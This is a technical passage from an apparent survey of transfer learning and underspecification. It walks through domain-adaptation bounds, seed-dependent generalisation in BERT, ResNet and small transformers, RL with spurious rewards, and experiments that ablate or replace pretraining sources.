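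Now suppose the person is Carl, who gives the same short answers as Anna and the opposite answer to every ten-week question. A is wrong about all of his ten-week answers and B about 70% of them, so $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the bound rises to 100%. If the engineers can't obtain ten-week answers, they collect the same data from Anna and Carl. Any method of estimating $\lambda$ from those data would give the same result for both, although the true values are 0 and 0.7, so nobody can measure $\lambda$ without target labels.

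The divergence is easier to estimate because it depends only on the inputs and the class of rules. Engineers can run A and B on ten-week questions and count disagreements without knowing the correct answers. For larger classes, Ben-David and colleagues propose training a classifier to tell which domain each unlabelled input came from. If the best classifier does no better than guessing, the divergence is 0, and if it separates the domains perfectly, the divergence is 2. For the version of the divergence used in the bound, the classifier must come from a particular class, whose members each mark the inputs on which some pair of rules disagree.

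The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. For a class with a VC dimension of 3 and 1,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain, this term is about 0.89 at 95% confidence. With 100,000 from each, it falls to about 0.11. Engineers would therefore rarely get a usable figure from the theorem, which is more useful for separating the things that can go wrong.

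More source data reduces only some of the error. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the bound with a sampling term, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of source examples, and terms for the differences between the two domains. Quadrupling the source data halves the sampling term and leaves the others unchanged.

Labels from the target do help. Suppose engineers choose a rule by its weighted error, with weight $\alpha$ on the target and $1-\alpha$ on the source. Ben-David and colleagues prove that its weighted error differs from its target error by at most

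$$(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\mathcal D_S,\mathcal D_T)+\lambda\big)$$

A higher $\alpha$ reduces this gap but makes the choice depend more on a few target examples, which may be unrepresentative. In the paper's experiments on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than using only one domain or weighting every example equally.

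### When source and target don't overlap

A simpler version of the bound uses the $L_1$ divergence, which is twice the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of inputs. If the domains share no inputs, the set of all source inputs has a probability of 1 in one domain and 0 in the other, so the divergence takes its maximum value of 2. The upper bound on the error rate is then at least 200%, which every rule satisfies because no error rate can exceed 100%.

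The version with $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is less strict because it counts only disagreements between rules in the class. That is why it gave 30% for A and B, even though no ten-week question has a time limit under two weeks. But a class rich enough to describe a trained neural network probably includes two rules that agree on every short question and disagree on nearly every ten-week one. Half the divergence is then close to 1, and the bound again rules out almost nothing.

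A predictor tested on short questions may still work on long ones, because the bound allows for the worst pair of rules in the class, and training might never produce either of them. As with Taylor's notion of analogous behaviour, the result depends on which rules training tends to produce. Researchers can investigate this by training many models in the same way and checking whether their answers still match when the inputs change.

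### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

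On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of pairs that exposes crude shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows whenever all of its words appear in the other sentence. It fails when the subject and object are swapped, because a doctor can visit a lawyer without the lawyer visiting the doctor. On pairs like this, where guessing would have scored 50%, the models averaged 19% and ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

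Nearly all the models did well when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer for a passive sentence, such as inferring "the senators helped the managers" from "the senators were helped by the managers", nearly all of them failed, and the best scored only 4%. A hospital that trained several models and looked for disagreement would have noticed the problem with swapped subjects, but not the one with passives.

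*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. It reports that the models that generalised and the models that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. The difference therefore seems more lasting than it would be if the better models were simply further along in the same training process.

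### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and looked for it in other fields. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Which predictor the engineers get then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

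The simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early data therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

For example, $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 20$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. In the model, about 3% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 58% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found parameters that fitted the early data identically but gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

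D'Amour and colleagues had simulated the data from the same model that they fitted, so one pair of parameters was correct on both the source and the target. In terms of Ben-David's bound, $\lambda$ was 0 and the whole problem lay in the divergence. They contrast this with structural failures, in which the wrong rule does best on the source. They mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. A rule that uses the ink does well on the source and badly on unmarked skin, while a rule that ignores it is somewhat less accurate on the source. No rule is best on both, so this kind of failure raises $\lambda$. Retraining the classifier with another seed would probably produce the same fault, whereas retraining an underspecified model might produce quite different behavior.

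For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same weights, which had been pretrained on 300 million images. They tested both groups on distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

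| | ImageNet | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, 50 copies** | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| **BiT, 30 copies** | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of a model that were practically indistinguishable on ImageNet differed up to 24 times as much on distorted pictures. The correlation between a copy's ImageNet score and its score on distorted pictures was too weak to distinguish from zero, so choosing the copy with the best ImageNet score would not have helped. Pretraining on far more images, as in the BiT models, raised accuracy on every test, but the copies still varied. They varied much less on ObjectNet, so the size of the problem depends on how the new inputs differ from the original ones.

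Medical models showed the same pattern. Ten networks for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in how fine-tuning began. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample alone did not explain the extra variation.

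McCoy and colleagues had kept BERT's pretraining fixed, but D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, the correlation between the models' scores and human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. D'Amour and colleagues also measured how strongly each model associated professions with women. The correlation between this measure and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that chose a model by its score on the similarity task would have had little idea how much the model relied on gender stereotypes.

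### Language models since 2025

More recent experiments have tried to identify the rules that models with equal scores learn. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, a string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every answer right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two numbers.

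All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "())(", some models followed the nesting rule and others only counted parentheses. A third group used a cruder rule, accepting any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These models must have used that rule only on strings unlike those in training, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ordinary strings. A test on ordinary strings could therefore correctly identify the rule a model used on them and still give the wrong idea of what the model would do on other strings.

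The choice depended on the seed, the number of layers and other training settings. For instance, one-layer models never learned nesting. Li and colleagues found a similar division among 79 models that turned statements into questions. Some moved the first auxiliary verb to the front, and others moved the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give the same result for "The dog will run" but not for "The dog that can bark will run".

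An active learner could settle the parentheses case with one label. If a person says that "())(" is wrong, that rules out both counting and the first-symbol rule. Li and colleagues had some success without such a label by examining how the models processed ordinary strings. Models that tracked the nesting internally usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings too.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied how pretraining affects what a model learns later. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were never given the cities' coordinates, so they had to learn the geography from the statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning problem used four cities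 that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

The 278 models differed only in their pretraining seed, and their final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median model got 89% of new problems right when the cities came from one group. On mixed problems, the models' best scores ranged from 7% to 50%. Low pretraining loss was a poor predictor of generalisation, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best, about the number expected by chance. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

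Yang and Park also trained weak models further to imitate a strong one. When a weak model learned to match the strong model's predictions on pretraining text, the two agreed more often, but the weak model's score on mixed problems stayed at 7%. When two weak models learned to match the strong model's internal activity instead, their scores rose to 28% and 27%. So even close agreement on the source doesn't mean that two models will learn the same thing from fine-tuning. Yang and Park repeated the internal-activity comparison in Pythia, a family of real language models. A weak version of the 160-million-parameter model reached 40.3% accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions after learning to match a strong version, compared with 25.6% after learning to match itself.

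Larger models may vary less from one training run to another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first converged and then diverged. Later in training, larger models converged again, while the smallest never did. Agreement was less reliable for rare words and for words that carry the content of a sentence. It is not clear how much reassurance the larger models' convergence offers, since next-word agreement didn't ensure similar fine-tuning in Yang and Park's experiment.

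Evidence about the largest models is hard to get, because few developers can afford to pretrain one several times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 new pretraining runs so that researchers could compare repeated runs of the same model. The runs cover five sizes of Pythia, the largest with 410 million parameters. Some were outliers, which nobody could have known from a single run.

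Missing overlap also affects large language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score responses. As the chatbot learns to score well, its responses become unlike those the reward model learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) identifies responses containing choices that the model that generated the original data would not have made. On pairs that included such a response, the reward model's accuracy fell to between 58% and 62% in three training runs, compared with 50% for guessing.

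Accuracy on the right inputs may not be enough either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which the most accurate reward model was not always the one that improved a language model most, even when accuracy was measured on the language model's own responses. One reason is that a reward model can rank responses correctly but give them such similar scores that the language model learns little.

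Statisticians call a set of equally accurate models that disagree a Rashomon set, and some are looking for ways to reconcile the models. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, correct outliers in the data, fix models that are biased near a particular input, and adjust pairs of models that disagree there. This reduced disagreement across several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive. But to detect the local biases, they need labelled validation examples from the region where the models disagree, and engineers don't have those for ten-week questions.

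## Removing or replacing the source to see whether performance needs it

The most direct test of causal dependence compares a pretrained network with one trained from scratch on the same target data. If $m$ is some measure of success, the source contributed

$$\Delta = m(\text{source, then target}) - m(\text{target only})$$

For the X-ray classifier, $\Delta$ was close to zero when measured by AUC. Another measure can give a different result for the same two models. For example, a source might leave final accuracy unchanged but cut training time to a quarter, or halve the number of X-rays that radiologists have to label. The result also depends on how well the engineers train the comparison model, because a poor one makes any source look necessary.

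### Giving the comparison model enough time

In 2018, most researchers who built object detectors started from ImageNet weights and thought detectors were hard to train without them. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* using COCO, a collection of about 118,000 photographs. The detector has to draw a box around each object and name it. Its score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

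He and colleagues made only two changes to help the from-scratch models. First, they changed the normalisation method. Normalisation usually rescales a network's internal activity using statistics from the batch of images it is processing, but detectors process too few images at a time for these statistics to be reliable. A pretrained network can reuse its ImageNet statistics, but a network with random weights has none, so they gave both models a method that works with small batches. They also trained for longer. After 180,000 updates, a usual length for fine-tuning, the pretrained ResNet-50 detector scored 40.3 and the from-scratch one 36.8. After 540,000 updates, they scored 41.1 and 41.3.

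Researchers who stopped at 180,000 updates would have concluded that the detector needed ImageNet. Kaiming He and colleagues consider the longer schedule fairer, because the pretrained model has already gone through 1.28 million ImageNet pictures 100 times. COCO pictures are much larger, so the two models process about the same number of pixels in total, roughly nine trillion each. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* therefore treats ImageNet pretraining mainly as a way to save time. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) later found much the same with a newer type of network. Pretraining made training on COCO about four times as fast, but pretraining on labelled images did not always produce a better detector than starting from random weights.

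He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO images. For the smaller sets, they chose training settings that suited the pretrained model and also used them for the from-scratch model, a choice that favoured pretraining.

| COCO pictures used for training | With ImageNet pretraining | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| **118,000** | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| **35,000** | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| **10,000** | 26.0 | 25.9 |
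| **3,500** | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| **1,000** | 9.9 | 3.5 |

The model trained from scratch stops catching up with the pretrained one when the training set shrinks to somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 pictures. With 1,000 training pictures, tuning its settings raised its score only from 3.5 to 5.4. It fitted those pictures as well as the pretrained model did, so more training would not have helped. But it did worse on new pictures, so pretraining was now improving generalisation as well as training speed.

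Performance depends on more than the number of pictures. On another dataset, PASCAL VOC, the from-scratch detector trained on about 15,000 pictures but scored only 77.6, compared with 82.7 for the pretrained one. The reason, He and colleagues suspect, is that VOC pictures contain about two objects each, while COCO pictures contain about seven. The task matters too. When the model had to locate parts of people's bodies, the from-scratch version caught up without any extra training. ImageNet labels identify what a picture shows but not where it appears, so they may help little with precise positions.

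The choice of network can also distort the comparison. Raghu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on their full set of about 250,000 retina images and got an AUC of 96.7% with pretraining on photographs and 96.4% without. With only 5,000 images, the gap was 2.4 points. But when both were trained from scratch on those 5,000 images, a network about a third of the size scored 1.4 points higher than ResNet-50. Choosing the smaller network would have closed more than half of the gap, so ResNet-50 needed pretraining partly because it was too large for the data.

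### How much target data the source is worth

We can also express the value of a source as an amount of target data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

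$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of model parameters. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted constants were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, roughly the length of a short novel. The formula gives

$$D_T = 19{,}000\times(3\times10^5)^{0.18}\times(4\times10^7)^{0.38}\approx 19{,}000\times 9.7\times 774\approx 1.4\times10^8$$

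Pretraining on text therefore helped as much as about 140 million characters of Python would have, or about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues estimated a ratio of about 1,000 from this model's measured performance, so the formula gives about half that value here.

The ratio falls quickly as fine-tuning data increase. Ten times as much Python raises $D_T$ by only 50%, so the ratio in the example drops from 475 to about 72. Pretraining on a source closer to Python increases $D_T$. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the constants changed to $k = 210{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.096$, which gives a $D_T$ of about 550 million characters in the same example.

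The formula applies only while $D_F$ is at most a tenth of the data the model would need to get within 1% of its best possible performance. When Python data were plentiful, the smallest models did better if trained from scratch. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fitted a different formula to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. This formula has a term that shrinks as pretraining data grow and a separate "transfer gap". The paper finds no theory reliable enough to settle which form is correct.

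Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the apparent transfer came from the Python already present in the internet text used for pretraining. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text. The researchers therefore added that much Python to the text. If Python already in the text had explained the original result, this should have doubled the effective data. Instead, it multiplied the effective data by 4.5, which suggests that the text had contained much less than 0.3% Python and that most of the benefit had come from elsewhere.

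### Sources that contain no relevant knowledge

A model that does better with pretraining has not necessarily learned anything relevant from the source. Pretraining might just give it weights that are easier to train. To separate these explanations, researchers replace the source with something that contains no relevant knowledge and calculate how much of the gain remains:

$$\text{share}=\frac{m(\text{substitute})-m(\text{random start})}{m(\text{real source})-m(\text{random start})}$$

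Raghu and colleagues replaced the ImageNet weights in each layer with random numbers drawn to have the same mean and variance. This kept the scale of the weights but destroyed every feature. With 10,000 retina images, the AUC was 93.3% from an ordinary random start, 94.8% from the ImageNet weights and 94.4% from the rescaled random weights. The rescaled random weights therefore achieved 73% of the 1.5-point gain without any feature from the photographs.

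Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) ran a similar test on text in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* They made documents by choosing at random from 5,000 three-letter strings, such as "aaa" and "baa". A program then "summarized" each document with simple operations, such as copying the sentence that contained a certain keyword. They pretrained a small version of the language model T5 on 100,000 of these document-summary pairs, fine-tuned it on real summaries and compared it with the standard T5, which was pretrained on real text. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how much a model's words overlap with those of a reference summary.

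| | Random start | Nonsense | Standard T5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN and Daily Mail articles** | 9.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 86% |
| **Basketball reports** | 4.0 | 39.1 | 37.5 | 105% |
| **XSum news articles** | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.2 | 36% |
| **Film reviews** | 10.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 | 38% |

On the first two tasks, which have longer summaries, a model pretrained without any real language kept nearly all of the gain, but it lost more than 60% of the gain on the other two.

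The nonsense documents contained no English, but a model could still learn to copy from them. In one pretraining task, the model received a document with its sentences shuffled and had to write it out in the right order. This raised the score on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 9.9 without pretraining to 28.6. When Krishna and colleagues had the model give only the correct order as a list of numbers, the score was 7.2. They also tried an older type of network with a built-in mechanism for copying words. It scored 29.7 from a random start, and pretraining on nonsense made almost no difference.

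Copying seems to explain much of the gain on news articles, where the first three sentences often make a good summary, but it doesn't explain all of pretraining's benefit. In another pretraining task, the model had to produce the second half of a document from an unrelated first half, so it had nothing to copy and no relationship to learn. Pretraining on this task did not help with news, but it raised the score on basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7. Krishna and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from better starting weights, though nobody has explained why those weights are better.

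Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, used the target data in place of an outside pretraining corpus. They pretrained a model on a set of texts without their labels, teaching it to detect words that another network had replaced, and then fine-tuned it on the same texts with the labels. They call this self-pretraining. It adds no outside data, so any benefit must come from the extra task.

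In PAWS, one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide whether two sentences with similar words mean the same thing. The model got 50.0% right from a random start, no better than guessing, and 97.3% after standard pretraining on Wikipedia and books. Self-pretraining, which used only the target data, reached 97.5%. The model therefore needed pretraining but not outside text, although the usual from-scratch comparison would suggest that it needed both.

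On average, self-pretraining produced 103.7% of the gain from standard pretraining, and it did better on seven of the ten datasets. The average is a little misleading, because the share can be large when there is almost nothing to gain. On a set of news articles, a share of 131% meant an accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 93.7% for standard pretraining. The share was 77% on MNLI, which had more room for improvement, and 78% on a question-answering task.

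All of these models were small by today's standards, and each had thousands of target examples or more. Krishna and colleagues point out that very large models such as GPT-3 could do tasks without fine-tuning, which clearly suggests that they gained knowledge from pretraining. Their own result applies to models that can learn a task from that task's data.

### Removing part of the source

An engineer may want to know which part of a source a model needs. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, studied this by dropping classes from ImageNet. They pretrained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the 1,000 classes, and adapted every one to the target task. The influence of a class $C$ on a target picture $t$ is then

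$$\mathrm{Infl}[C\to t]=\mathbb{E}_S[f(t;S)\mid C\subset S]-\mathbb{E}_S[f(t;S)\mid C\not\subset S]$$

Here $S$ is the set of classes used in pretraining and $f(t;S)$ is the probability that the finished model assigns to the correct label. For example, if models pretrained with the ostrich class assign an average probability of 0.80 to the correct label for a bird picture, and models pretrained without it assign 0.75, the ostrich class has an influence of 0.05 on that picture.

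With CIFAR-10 as the target, the most helpful source classes were usually close relatives of the target classes. "Tailed frog" helped the model recognise frogs, and "sorrel horse" helped it recognise horses. Some resemblances were less obvious. The pictures that gained most from the "rapeseed" class were yellow-green, and those that gained most from "starfish" had a similar shape. When Jain and colleagues removed the most helpful classes, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the most harmful classes raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.6%.

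People are not very good at guessing which classes matter. Jain and colleagues also tried keeping only the ImageNet classes whose names were directly related to the target classes. This did worse than using all of ImageNet on seven of the eight tasks where they tried it. On one task, identifying car models, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 21.7%.

When they measured the influence of individual pictures, they also found that the most helpful source pictures were often copies of pictures in the target's test set. The model did better with them because it had already seen part of the test, so a high $\Delta$ would have overstated how well it had learned to handle new pictures.

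This method takes a lot of computation. Each network took about half an hour to pretrain, so 7,540 would take one graphics processor more than five months. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) looks for less compute-intensive ways to choose which source classes to remove. Most researchers can't afford to repeat a large language model's pretraining even once, so they have had to find other tests.

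### Language models that improve with random rewards

Researchers can leave a language model's pretraining unchanged and remove the useful information from its later training. If the model still improves, it can't have learned the improvement from the later training.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Correct solutions earn a reward, and training makes the words in the better-rewarded solutions more likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the checks with rewards unrelated to the answer.

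*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, when trained with random rewards, and 29.1 points when trained with correct ones. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But rewards that worked for Qwen models often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, two other model families. The later training was the same, so the difference had to come from the models themselves.

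Random rewards are as likely to go to a bad solution as a good one, yet they can have a consistent effect. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how far each round of training can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 could then fall no lower than 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible to reach. Clipping can therefore restrict how much less likely the word becomes, but not how much more likely. On this account, many random rewards together make a model do more of what it was already inclined to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math was to reason in the style of computer code.

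*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposed instead that the test problems had leaked into the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and gives the main evidence. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the Qwen model came out. On a set of problems that had not leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

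The evidence for leakage is strong, but leakage may not explain all of the gains from random rewards. A third explanation is that clipping has too little effect to matter and that stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. *Checking the Checkers* cites gains in models other than Qwen as support for this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

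All three explanations attribute the gain to something the model had before reinforcement learning began. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests this more directly by changing only the pretraining. It compares two versions of the same OLMo 2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and one trained on another 5 billion. Both then received the same solutions and the same random rewards, so luck in which solutions were rewarded can't explain why their results differed. Adding little more than 0.1% to the training text was enough to change the effect of the later training, though the added text came from a new stage of training and may have been of a different kind.

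Some researchers have concluded from such results that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what pretraining has already put into a model. One argument for this is that a model without the needed skills would almost never earn a reward for a correct final answer. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it completes the solution about once in ten billion attempts, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from.

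*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that this limit comes from the rewards. If the model in the example were rewarded for each correct step, it would receive its first reward after about ten attempts and could build up the solution from there. In the paper's experiments, frequent and accurate rewards taught models behaviour that was almost absent after pretraining. These were controlled tests on generating simple sequences, so it is unclear how often developers could design such rewards for real tasks. The paper also found that random rewards on a broad range of prompts made models much worse.

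How much a model depends on pretraining therefore varies with the later training, just as it varied with the number of pictures in COCO. Most of Qwen2.5-Math's improvement on MATH-500 did not require correct rewards, but we can't conclude from this whether the model could have learned to solve the same problems with better rewards and less pretraining.

### When the model could have learned the same thing anyway

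Even a perfect comparison has a logical limit. Suppose an X-ray classifier needs to detect edges. It can inherit edge detectors from ImageNet or learn them from the X-rays. Write $s = 1$ if it had the source and $t = 1$ if there are enough X-rays to learn edges from. It will have edge detectors if either condition holds:

$$e = \max(s, t)$$

Removing the source changes nothing when $t = 1$, since $e$ is 1 either way, but it removes the edge detectors when $t = 0$. The COCO results in the table fit this pattern. A detector could learn what it needed without ImageNet from 10,000 or more pictures, but not from 3,500.

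Even when $\Delta$ is zero, the finished classifier may still use the edge detectors it inherited. He and colleagues mention that engineers often freeze the first few layers during fine-tuning. A model trained this way passes every picture through filters it learned from ImageNet, so it uses the source, but a model trained from scratch could learn its own filters and be just as accurate. A hospital can learn from the comparison whether it could do without ImageNet, but not whether its present classifier relies on ImageNet features.

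This matters if the inherited features and the ones learned from scratch behave differently on other inputs. If the hospital bought a new scanner whose images the ImageNet filters handle poorly, its classifier could fail, even though removing ImageNet pretraining had not changed the test score.

There is some evidence that replacing the source can change which mistakes a model makes while hardly changing how many. Krishna and colleagues compared pairs of models from their self-pretraining experiments on 43 megabytes of questions from an online forum, where the task was to spot questions that meant the same thing. Accuracy was 90.7% with self-pretraining and 90.3% with standard pretraining. When they paired a model of each kind, exactly one of the two was right on 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 5% for two models with the same pretraining.

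Parts of a source can stand in for one another too. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and Jain and colleagues expected that removing one breed would make little difference, while removing all of them might matter a great deal. That is why they removed half of the classes at a time. Their method helps when a few classes overlap, but not when many do. If any one of $k$ classes is enough to teach a feature, a class shows its effect only when the other $k-1$ are missing. In a random half of ImageNet, the chance of that is about

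$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k-1}$$

The measured influence is half of the true effect with two classes, a sixteenth with five, and practically zero with 100. Researchers could remove all the dog classes together, but only if they already suspected that the classes were interchangeable. In a language model's pretraining text, thousands of documents may teach the same fact or skill, and nobody has a list of them.

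Researchers can also read too much into a large $\Delta$. It shows that pretraining improved the model's performance, but the rescaled random weights and the nonsense documents produced large gains without any relevant knowledge. Researchers have to examine the finished model itself to find out what it gained from its source, for instance by comparing its layers before and after fine-tuning or by testing what it learns from photographs cut into blocks and shuffled.

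## Finding reused features inside the trained network

Researchers have several methods for finding features that a trained network inherited from its source. Some only observe the network's activity, and others change part of the network and measure the effect on its answers.

### Moving layers into a new network

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network classifies B as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features suit both tasks.

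If the network with frozen layers copied from network A does worse on task B, the copied features may be too specific to task A. The drop may also occur because layers learn together, and a later layer may rely on details of an earlier one in a way that it can't relearn once the earlier layer is frozen. Yosinski and colleagues tested for this with a control in which the frozen layers came from network B itself. Those features were learned for task B, so any drop in performance must come from splitting up the layers.

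The network trained entirely on B got 62.5% of new pictures right. Copying one or two layers barely lowered accuracy, whether they came from the network trained on A or the one trained on B. Copying four or five layers lowered accuracy even in the control, where the copied layers came from B, so most of the loss at that depth came from separating layers that had been trained together, not from specialisation for A. With six or seven copied layers, accuracy had nearly recovered in the control but not in the network with layers from A, so these later features were specialised for A.

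Transfer was worse when the two halves had less in common. Copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones, compared with 8 points when the split was random. Layers from the distant task still did better than random filters, which brought accuracy close to chance when used in three or more layers.

Yosinski and colleagues also let the copied layers continue learning. These networks scored 1.6 points higher on average than the network trained only on B, and 2.1 points higher with at least five copied layers. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because the control networks trained for just as long without a similar improvement.

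The frozen version shows what inherited features can do unchanged, but fine-tuning may alter them. *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding* (Thomas, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2021) tested how well two types of network could identify from a brain scan which of four kinds of picture a person was viewing. With pretrained weights frozen below the output layer, the networks scored 54.7% and 64.5%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the scores to 82.1% and 83.5%, about 1.2 points above training from scratch. Thomas and colleagues conclude from the networks' internal activity that pretraining helped because the networks could reuse many of the features they had learned from it. The frozen scores suggest that those features needed a good deal of adjustment first.

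### Shuffled pictures and shared mistakes

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared four versions of ResNet-50: one with random weights, one pretrained on ImageNet, one trained on the target dataset from random weights, and one fine-tuned on the target dataset from the pretrained weights. The targets were CheXpert and three image sets of everyday objects: photographs, clipart and quick drawings from an online game. They used 50,000 training images for each target.

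One experiment separated visual features from other benefits of pretraining by cutting the target images into square blocks, shuffling the blocks, and training on the result. The images were 224 pixels wide, so a block of that size left the picture unchanged. Blocks of one pixel destroyed every shape but kept all the colours. A feature that detects outlines is no use on such an image, so any remaining benefit of pretraining must have another source.

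On unshuffled clipart, the fine-tuned model got 74.3% right and the from-scratch one 57.9%. Neyshabur and colleagues measure the difference relative to the fine-tuned score:

$$\frac{74.3-57.9}{74.3}\approx 22\%$$

This relative gap shrank on photographs and clipart as the blocks got smaller, which is expected if pretraining helps through visual features. It did not shrink on the drawings, which look least like ImageNet photographs. Pretrained models learned at a fairly steady speed at every block size, while models trained from scratch learned much more slowly as the blocks got smaller.

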